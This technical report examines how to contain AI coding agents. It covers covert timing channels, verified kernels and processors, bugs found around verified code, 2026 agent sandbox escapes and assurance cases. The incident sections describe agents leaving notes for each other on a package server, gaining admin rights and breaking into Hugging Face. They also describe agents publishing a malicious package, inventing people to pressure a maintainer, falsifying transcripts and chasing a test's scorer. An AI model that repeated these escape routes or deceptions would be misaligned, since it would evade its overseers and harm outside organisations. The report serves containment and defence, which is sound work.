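The company's claim covers one task. In an hour-long task, a channel of 10 bits a second can carry 4,500 bytes, enough for every password in the project and a page or two of code. To include timing in its claim, the company could follow Lampson and promise that no task leaks more than 5 kilobytes. That would be much more honest than claiming no leakage at all. It would rule out the theft of the whole project in one task, but it would offer little protection if the project's files contained an important password.

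A slow channel can be more dangerous than the arithmetic suggests. If a thousand agents could each reach the weights and each had a separate channel, together they would need 25 years instead of 25,000. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the agent only has to send the key. Experiments also measure only how fast somebody managed to send data, and a cleverer sender might do better.

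### Time protection and verified timing isolation

seL4's creators call their remedy time protection, by analogy with the memory protection that kernels already provide. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches. When it switches partitions, it clears the parts of the processor that it can't divide and makes every switch take the same length of time. The seL4 proofs don't cover time protection, since they leave out both the division of caches and time.

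To make every switch take equally long, engineers need to know how long the slowest possible switch takes, so that the kernel can always wait that long. Heiser reports that seL4 has a sound analysis of its longest execution times, and that no other kernel with memory protection is known to have one. The original analysis covered an Arm design that is now mostly obsolete. It went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and the group has since redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. The new analysis therefore doesn't cover the company's best match among the verified builds, which was a 64-bit Arm machine. Nor does a limit on execution time prove that nothing leaks, because a request that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 microseconds stays within a limit of 10, and its timing can still reveal something.

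A kernel can clear leftover processor state only if the processor provides a way to do it, so Wistoff and colleagues, including Heiser, gave a RISC-V processor an instruction that resets this state. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in experiments with the instruction, timing no longer depended on what had run before, with little slowdown. These measurements are good evidence, but they can miss a channel that nobody thought to test.

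Lau and colleagues went further and proved timing isolation for a processor design with two cores. They call the property strong isolation. It means that programs on one machine behave as if they were on separate machines, connected only by channels that the designers chose. Suppose two programs hold secrets k₁ and k₂, and let o be what the real machine sends to the outside world in one clock cycle. Now imagine two separate machines, one holding only k₁ and the other only k₂, which send o₁ and o₂ in that cycle. In simplified form, the theorem is:

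> In every clock cycle, o = σ(o₁, o₂).

Here σ merges outputs by taking each device's output from whichever program currently controls that device. The second machine never had k₁, so nothing about o₂ can depend on k₁, including the cycle in which it appears. The specification doesn't list caches, buffers or any other path for leaks, so it also rules out paths in this design that nobody has discovered yet.

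The design achieves this by wasting some capacity. The two cores take turns at the shared memory on a fixed schedule, whether or not they need it, and a core clears its leftover state before it starts another program. The specification is 280 lines long, short enough for a person to check, while the proof for the basic design is about 13,000 lines. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and required no change to the main proof, while adding caches took three to four weeks.

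One of their examples shows why a proof is worth the effort. Clearing a cache line by line is slow, so a designer might number each switch between programs and ignore any cache line marked with an old number. When the counter reaches its limit and restarts, some old lines look current and the isolation fails. Tests could easily miss this because it happens only after the counter has used every number, but the specification rules it out.

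Even this theorem would not completely contain a hostile agent. The design reveals which programs are running, and a hostile program can choose when to stop. The time it takes to clear the caches can also depend on what the program did. Lau and colleagues say that making this time constant would be straightforward to specify but might slow the machine unacceptably. They leave it to programmers to ensure that a program doesn't leak its own secrets, which doesn't help when the program is the agent. They also chose a simple processor that is not representative of commercial ones, and ran its programs in simulation.

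Drean and colleagues made the opposite trade-off with Citadel, a two-core processor on reprogrammable hardware that boots Linux and lets protected programs share memory with the rest of the system. Citadel restricts the processor's guessing where shared memory is involved, so that an attacker learns only what the program's accesses to shared memory would have revealed without guessing. Their own Spectre attack worked on an unprotected version and failed on the final one, and the protected programs they tested ran less than 5% slower. Turning off guessing entirely added 882% to the running time of a cryptographic library. A processor like Citadel could protect the gateway's password from the agent, but its protection explicitly excludes programs that leak their own secrets.

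Until verified processors are on sale, the company can get much of the benefit of strong isolation by giving the agent its own physical machine, so that no outsider's program shares its caches. The agent could still signal through the timing of its package requests. It would also still share caches with the gateway and the hypervisor unless they moved to other hardware, or at least other cores.

### Verified distributed systems and a verified compiler

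Bug hunters have tested verified software too, and have found few bugs in the proved code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The rules for keeping those copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. The team read the code, compared the systems with each other, and ran them under network and disk faults that the operating system permits, such as a message delivered twice.

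A search lasting more than eight months found 16 bugs. None were in the proved rules for reaching agreement, although the search specifically covered those rules. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in such rules.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of those could make a server crash or hang. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A bug in Verdi matters more for containment. The unproved code that packed messages didn't properly separate a client's data from the commands around it, so one request could turn into several. Moon and Varshney's verified layer for AI agents also relies on unproved code to read the model's output, and a similar mistake there could undermine the layer's policy.

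One shim-layer bug is harder to classify because the crash happened in code that a tool had generated from proved code. Verdi crashed when a computer that had been offline fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The logic was correct, but the program ran out of a type of working memory that the proof treated as unlimited. Like the clock missing from seL4's model, this memory limit is a feature of the real machine that the proof leaves out.

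The specifications contained two more bugs. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and IronFleet still passed verification because the specification didn't require the filter. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew this and defined the property differently. In Chapar, an example program checked a condition that the previous line had already established, so the check could never fail.

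The last three bugs were in the tools that ran the proofs, and two of those could make the tools accept an incorrect program.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but an earlier study of a different kind of program found the same pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. Each generated program has only one correct meaning, so if two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested could both crash and silently produce wrong code.

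CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers, found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code. They were in its unproved front end, which reads the program and prepares it for translation. Two more bugs came from the formal model of a processor. The model left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that didn't exist. CompCert's developers had assumed that the tool that processes its output would catch this error, and it did.

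Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved middle section after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers had many bugs there. This is strong evidence because they designed Csmith to find bugs in exactly that part of a compiler.

### Bug hunts with AI

AI has made such searches much cheaper. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes one from April 2026. The target was lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data d smaller than a gigabyte:

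> decompress(compress(d)) = d

The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't stop looking once it learned the code had proofs, and told it to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran lean-zip about 105 million times in roughly 19 hours on altered and malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The cause was the kind of arithmetic flaw that Blain's tool looks for. Claude also found that a malformed archive could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The theorem above doesn't protect against such a file, because an attacker's file doesn't have to come from the compressor.

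Verified cryptography has a longer and more disputed record. Bhargavan helped create HACL*, a library that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of about 135,000 lines generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unproved C, little more than 1% of the total. Bhargavan writes that in nine years the developers twice found bugs in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the unproved C. Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library.

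*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026; last revised in June) is much more critical, presenting 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, including an incorrect specification of multiplication that made the proofs relying on it unsound.

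Both accounts may be literally true, since a wrong specification is not code that runs. But people choose a verified library because they want a good reason to believe that its code is right, and a false proof doesn't give them one. Kobeissi's four cases are the best evidence here against trusting whatever is inside a proof's boundary, but they don't show that the proof method fails when the specification is right.

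### Translations and tools

A proof can also be about a slightly different program from the one that runs. Parts of libcrux depend on hax, a tool that translates code in the programming language Rust into a language for proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies places where that translation distorts security properties. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a similar mismatch inside Lean. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's core was not at fault, because the false proof worked only by having Lean trust the compiled code, and Lean included that in its list of the proof's assumptions.

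*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports bugs of this type in Verus, the tool behind VeriSMo and some of the proofs about Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine. Verus translates a program and its specification into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. If the translation is wrong, the solver can still give the correct answer for the formula it receives, and an independent check of that answer will also pass. The existence of such bugs doesn't mean that any particular proof relied on one.

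AI systems also help find these bugs. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6, and Lean (2026) reports that a user working with GPT-5.6 Sol found a flaw in Lean's core that July. A program could exploit that flaw only if it ran in the same process as the checker, where it already had simpler ways to cheat.

Making proofs easier to produce may move the problem from the code to the specifications. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI-written proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Each proof concerned a short program that called the library in one particular way, so it wouldn't cover a program that made the same calls in a different order. A buyer who saw only the word "verified" would not know about this limit.

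*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI agents wrote and proved. An encoder for a cryptographic method worked with only one of the method's standard settings. Another component put parts of a key calculation in the wrong order and still passed every check, because nobody had specified the order. In a third case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found that independent reviewers who looked for concrete counterexamples caught defects that the agents' own tests had missed, including some in published standards. But nearly all of its agents used the same model, so they may miss the same defects.

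### Testing the edges

The table sorts the bugs from the four studies that reported each bug's location. It leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues didn't trace to a part of the compiler.

| Study | Proved code | Specifications, models and proofs | Tools and runtime | Unproved surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11, including the crash in generated code |
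| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| kirancodes.me, lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kobeissi, two cryptographic libraries | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The zeros in the first column are impressive, but they partly reflect how bugs are classified. When code meets its specification but the result is still harmful, the bug is counted in the second column. This distinction matters little to someone who needs an agent to stay contained.

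The pattern does show where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that targeted the places where the proved code met everything else, rather than the proved code itself, and these tests detected 13 of their 16 bugs. The company could test its gateway the same way by sending it requests that are too long, cut short or repeated, and by making its disk and network fail mid-task. It could also break a safeguard in the verified code and check that the proof then fails. If the proof still passes, as it did when Fonseca and colleagues removed IronFleet's filter, the specification never required that safeguard.

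The developers can also extend the proof to cover the code at its edge. After the reports from Yang and colleagues, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end code where the bugs had been. The seL4 team found several of the problems it fixed in July 2026 while proving its real-time version and porting that proof to 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 release notes. The company can't do the same for the processor, because it can't prove anything about a commercial chip whose design it has never seen. It has to decide instead what the agent's machine shares with other programs and which secrets to keep off it.

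## What the 2026 incident reports show about configuration and networks

In the main containment failures of 2026, the agents got out through network connections that someone had allowed or forgotten to close, without exploiting caches or memory faults. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations. Most of the tests measured hacking ability, so the testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. That left the sandbox and the network rules as the main means of containment.

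### OpenAI's package server

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into practice programs. Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI meant to isolate it from the internet, OpenAI's internal systems and the other agents. The agents got ordinary software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted itself.

The containment claim in the running example assumes that such a server stores nothing the agent writes and forwards nothing on its behalf. At OpenAI both assumptions were false well before July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote a file to the server on April 20. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password for the server, so they could do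 this without breaking into anything. On May 26 agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.

A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were passing notes and using the server to reach other parts of the network, but advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it failed. Staff then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the server with the known flaws blocked, and restarted the hacking tests on July 7.

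The repair held for about a day. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using passwords they had found online and weaknesses in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories.

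OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, they were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

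Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced it on July 16. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about odd behaviour inside OpenAI's network finally led the company to its own agents, eleven and a half days after they had reached the internet. OpenAI needed another day to connect the alert to Hugging Face.

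Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and took full control of a computer running the package server. A containment claim therefore needs more than an alert, since agents working at this speed can do a lot of damage before people respond.

### Which steps stronger isolation would have stopped

Suppose OpenAI had run every agent and the package server in separate partitions on seL4. The agents need to request packages and receive them, so for any two agents A and B the policy would have to include:

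> A ⇝ server
> server ⇝ B

This policy doesn't let A send anything directly to B, so the confidentiality theorem rules out a direct path through the storage it models. But A can still leave a message on the server, and the server can still pass it to B. METR points out that agents could do this with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to isolate its users' activity from one another. Cutting the agents' permissions to the minimum would therefore have left this path open. To close it, OpenAI would have needed a separate server for each agent, or one that revealed nothing about other agents' requests.

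A verified kernel would not have blocked the agents' route to the internet either. The package server was allowed to contact outside computers, and a flaw in its software let agents use that permission. The server would have had the same permission and flaw on seL4. A reachability analysis that treated every service as a possible relay would have identified this route, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

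Stronger isolation is more relevant to what happened on July 9, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and a second agent did the same later that day. If they got through because of a bug in the kernel that the container shared with the virtual machine, giving each agent its own kernel would probably have helped. If instead somebody gave the container too many rights, a verified kernel would have enforced those rights correctly and still let the agents through. A verified hypervisor would not have prevented this step, because the agents took control inside the virtual machine without breaking out of it.

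After taking control of the whole virtual machine, the second agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. This is the best evidence in the case for putting controls in layers. The controls worked as intended on the path they covered, but the agent then went through the package server instead. Taking over the virtual machine was unnecessary, since other agents had already reached the internet the day before.

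On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from the package server's container to the computer underneath. This is the step that a verified system would most clearly have limited, though an up-to-date kernel might also have stopped them. If the server had run in its own virtual machine on a verified hypervisor, the flaw would have given them control of that virtual machine but nothing below it, as long as the hypervisor's assumptions held. This could have protected much of OpenAI's infrastructure. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because according to OpenAI, the attack on its own infrastructure was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

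OpenAI has since moved these workloads into microVMs and removed Artifactory, the package server, from the environment. Removing Artifactory probably matters more for the Hugging Face breach than the move to microVMs.

### Offline machines with internet access

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines, set up by the outside testing firm Irregular, were connected to the internet. Neither firm knew about the connection, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between them.

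Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. In four of the six, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude couldn't reach the practice target, found the real company, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the last, Claude looked through roughly 9,000 possible targets on the internet, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

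The agents used an open connection and did not break through any layer of isolation. A verified kernel or hypervisor would have carried the same traffic. The network analyses that companies already run on cloud settings look for this kind of direct path. An even simpler check would have been to try loading a public web page from one of the machines before the test began.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed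 signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated and had acted accordingly. Anthropic now thinks this view was too generous. Its staff reran the malicious package case from various points, making it clearer each time that the environment was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

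The lesson for a containment claim is the same whether the agent was honestly mistaken or reckless. The prompt described a boundary that didn't exist, and neither kind of agent will supply the missing boundary. A more accurate prompt might have reduced the harm, but Anthropic's experiments give little reason to rely on one.

Irregular's mistake affected other laboratories too. OpenAI (2026) reports that on July 29 Irregular told it about a similar incident, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had accessed the internet and broken into another organisation's systems, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Shepparton News, *Meta’s AI model hacked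 another company during testing*). Meta also blamed a misconfiguration and promised its own report (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026).

Three laboratories could each have told the public that their tests ran offline, but their statements would not have been independent evidence, because all three depended on how one firm had configured its machines.

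### A test with the internet left on

In AISI's case, agents under test also acted against real people and organisations, but AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond what it had meant to allow. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

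AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, isolated from its own systems. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so the incident was not a sandbox escape. The agents could reach every other machine because AISI had deliberately left their network access open. The programmer Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing at all, and found the attacks entirely unsurprising given that choice.

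The failure was in the scope of the test, meaning what the agents were allowed to do. AISI intended them to attack only its simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed those networks and named several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet. No technical control enforced the rest of the rule. AISI could truthfully have claimed that its agents had not escaped into its own systems, but that would not have helped the maintainer of the software project.

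A verified hypervisor would have strengthened a boundary that nobody attacked. A network filter that allowed only downloads from an approved list would have stopped much more, but the Cowork leak and OpenAI's package server both show that an approved service can carry unapproved traffic.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. General security monitoring detected the traffic because it was unusual, but AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. An agent using only ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer.

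### OpenAI's escape in September

OpenAI tightened its network controls in August, but on September 20 an agent got out again. It was working on an information-search task and wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it could use a service that looks up website addresses, and it sent questions to a public chatbot through that service. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission of "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

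The harm appears to have been slight, but the design error was the same as in July. A service inside the boundary could contact computers outside it, and the people who drew the boundary hadn't treated that service as a way out. A verified kernel would again not have helped. Address lookup is also easy to miss because engineers tend to think of it as part of the network's basic infrastructure.

Detection had improved considerably. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it fixed the problem.

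### The cases compared

| Case | Boundary claimed | What failed | Who noticed, and how late | Would a verified kernel or hypervisor have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No internet access and no contact between agents | Package server's software and permissions | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, 11½ days after the July escape | No, but it could have limited the takeover of OpenAI's own computers |
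| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | No internet access | Network configuration | Anthropic, after about three months for the earliest case in its first review and seven for the case it missed | No |
| OpenAI's and Meta's tests at Irregular | No internet access | The same configuration | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29; delays unclear | No |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks only | Scope, which no network rule enforced | AISI's security staff, after three days | No |
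| OpenAI, September | No internet access | Network restrictions | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | No |

These cases hardly tested the hypervisor, because an agent with an open connection or a useful package server has no reason to attack it. The last column is therefore not evidence that kernels and hypervisors don't matter. Some agents did attack lower layers, taking over the virtual machine on July 9 and the computer under the package server ten days later. As laboratories close the easy routes, more agents will probably try the hard ones, and proofs about those layers will become more valuable.

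The Claude Mythos model's escape from a sandbox in April is hard to place in the table. The model apparently announced the escape itself. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that Sam Bowman, Anthropic's head of model safety, received an email from the model, then still under test, saying that it was surfing the internet. Without knowing which layer failed, nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether a verified layer would have held. The email revealed the escape quickly, but a containment claim should not rely on the agent to report its own escape.

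### How often such failures happen

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many of the runs had a working internet connection and a reason to use it. A run on a properly closed machine doesn't show what the agent would have done on an open one. At AISI, every run had internet access, and agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Mythos 5 alone overstepped in nine of 43, or 21%. AISI counted milder actions than Anthropic did, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Neither set measures how likely a sandbox somewhere else is to be misconfigured.

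The known cases also come from deliberate searches. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and its first search missed the oldest. The larger scan is better evidence, since it found the same four incidents again and nothing else of that severity, but it relied on Claude to judge the transcripts that an initial filter had selected. In separate tests of its new monitors, Anthropic found that one kind would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A reviewer with the same weakness could miss the same sort of incident in repeated searches.

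Even the records of a known incident can be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on July 7 to 13, and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR's remit didn't include checking OpenAI's own report. Its account of what the agents did is the most independent available, but it can't be used to confirm OpenAI's version of the earlier warnings or the later repairs.

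By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents, according to Kahn. In one, in June, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Transluce, a research firm, has reported signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

A laboratory that has never reported an escape may have good containment or may not have checked for escapes. Anthropic, for example, did not know until July 23 that any agent had escaped from its tests at Irregular, although the first had done so in January.

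## How an assurance case joins proofs, tests and assumptions

In most of the 2026 incidents, a laboratory relied on an assumption it hadn't checked, such as that a package server would forward nothing or that a test machine had no internet connection. The writers of an assurance case have to list everything their claim relies on and find evidence for each item.

### The parts of a case and how to draw them

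Assurance cases began as safety cases, which *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces to the nuclear industry. From the 1970s, a safety case needed an explicit argument for how the design, checks and tests combine to make a system safe (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020). Petrochemical plants are among the sites that must now submit one to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists standards that recommend assurance cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

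The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Under an earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), an assurance case includes a top claim about a property of a system, a systematic argument for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind the argument. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), specifies the vocabulary and structure but "does not place requirements on the quality of the contents", so a case can follow the standard and still be wrong.

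Safety cases used to consist almost entirely of prose, which the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation* describes as unclear and badly structured. Researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw the argument as a diagram. Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE), the other common notation, dates from the same decade and differs from GSN mainly in its names for the parts of an argument.

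| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the case says is true | Goal | Claim | "The agent cannot change the network rules" |
| The setting in which it is true | Context | Description attached to the claim | This server, with these settings |
| The reasoning from subclaims to a claim | Strategy | Argument | "Take each layer in turn" |
| Observations and results | Solution | Evidence | The record of a proof check |
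| A statement accepted without support | Assumption | Claim marked as an assumption | "The processor works as specified" |

In most assurance cases, the top claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, and each line of argument should end in evidence or a stated assumption. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true.

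### How a proof enters a case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat a proof as a calculation that somebody does elsewhere. The case doesn't repeat it, and only cites the result as evidence for a claim such as "this code meets this specification". They then separate what the evidence measures from what makes it useful. For the seL4 kernel under the coding agent, the two claims might be:

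The proof checker accepted a proof that, in this build of seL4, a program can change only what it has authority to change. The useful claim is that, on this server, the agent cannot change the gateway's network rules.

The measured claim is about a mathematical model, while the useful one is about a computer in a particular room. To get from one to the other, the company needs every assumption of the theorem to be true of that computer. If T is the measured claim, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and U is the useful claim, the step is:

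> (T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies U

Each assumption therefore becomes a subclaim, which the theorem can't support because its proof assumes it. For example, seL4's assumption about direct memory access becomes "the network card can write only to the gateway's memory". The company could support this subclaim by reviewing the card's driver and testing the hardware unit that restricts the card. That evidence is weaker than a proof, and the useful claim can't be better supported than this subclaim.

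Bloomfield and Rushby call a step deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. In many existing assurance cases, the subclaims only make that claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive eventually, because when the subclaims don't guarantee the claim, a subclaim is usually missing. Often it is a side-claim stating that the list of subclaims is complete.

Writing out the steps also helps the company choose which theorem to rely on. To send the project's code anywhere, the agent has to change something outside its own memory, even if only the place where it leaves a message. seL4's integrity theorem limits such changes to the request buffer, which the gateway reads, so the company doesn't need the confidentiality theorem for this claim. This helps because the confidentiality theorem's published conditions rule out device interrupts, which an ordinary network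 card uses. The company would need that theorem to also promise that the agent can't read the gateway's password.

### A containment case for the coding agent

Suppose the company runs the agent on one core of a 64-bit Arm machine, in a virtual machine on seL4. A separate partition holds the gateway, which controls the network card and connects to the package server and the relay to the model. The company would have to collect the evidence below.

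- Top claim: during one task, the agent cannot change anything outside its virtual machine, or pass the project's code, data or passwords to anyone outside it, except by requesting approved packages and exchanging text with its model.
  - Context: a named model, harness, server and group of settings. The agent is hostile and controls everything inside the virtual machine. Signals through timing or machine load are out of scope.
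  - Argument: take each layer between the agent and the outside in turn.
  - Side-claim: there is no other way out. Evidence: a design review by people who didn't build the server.
  - Branch 1, hypervisor: seL4 lets the agent change only its own memory and the request buffer.
    - Evidence: the machine-checked integrity theorem for 64-bit Arm.
    - 1.1 The server runs the build that the theorem covers. Evidence: a comparison of the installed kernel with the verified configuration.
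    - 1.2 The compiler, boot code, assembly code and cache management work correctly. Evidence: code reviews, tests and the record of past bugs.
  - Branch 2, hardware: the machine behaves as the theorem assumes.
    - 2.1 The processor carries out instructions as the formal model predicts. Evidence: the maker's list of known faults, and tests.
    - 2.2 The network card can write only to the gateway's memory. Evidence: a driver review, and tests in which the card tries to write elsewhere.
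    - 2.3 Stored values change only when something writes to them. Evidence: stress tests of these memory chips.
  - Branch 3, configuration: the settings give the agent only the intended rights and connections.
    - 3.1 The agent holds no other capabilities and cannot acquire any. Evidence: an automatic check of the capDL file, and tests of the start-up program that installs it.
    - 3.2 The network has no path from the agent to the internet except through the relay. Evidence: a reachability analysis that treats every service as a possible relay.
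  - Branch 4, package server and other services: these do nothing for the agent beyond the two exceptions.
    - 4.1 The gateway forwards only requests for approved packages and text for the model. Evidence: a proof about its filter, and tests with malformed requests.
    - 4.2 The package server keeps nothing the agent writes and forwards nothing on its behalf. Evidence: a review of its software and settings.
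    - 4.3 The relay sends text only to the model, through the company's own account. Evidence: tests with another account's password.
  - Branch 5, monitoring: branches 1 to 4 stay true until the task ends, or the company stops the task before the agent can exploit the change.
    - Evidence: a lock on the settings, and drills in which staff open a forbidden connection and time the shutdown.

The kernel theorem supports one line of this case. Solvers and smaller proofs can provide much of the evidence for branch 3 and the gateway's filter, but nearly everything else rests on tests, reviews and what suppliers publish. The case would still have been useful to OpenAI before July, because somebody would have had to examine the package server closely to support line 4.2.

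Branch 5 is the hardest to word because an alert doesn't make anything impossible. The case still needs it because the company checks the other four branches before a task starts, but the claim covers the whole task. The drills have to include the shutdown as well as the alarm, since in OpenAI's September escape the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown didn't.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

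A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if the company has changed its gateway since testing it last year, those tests may reveal little about the current version. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent reached a public website.

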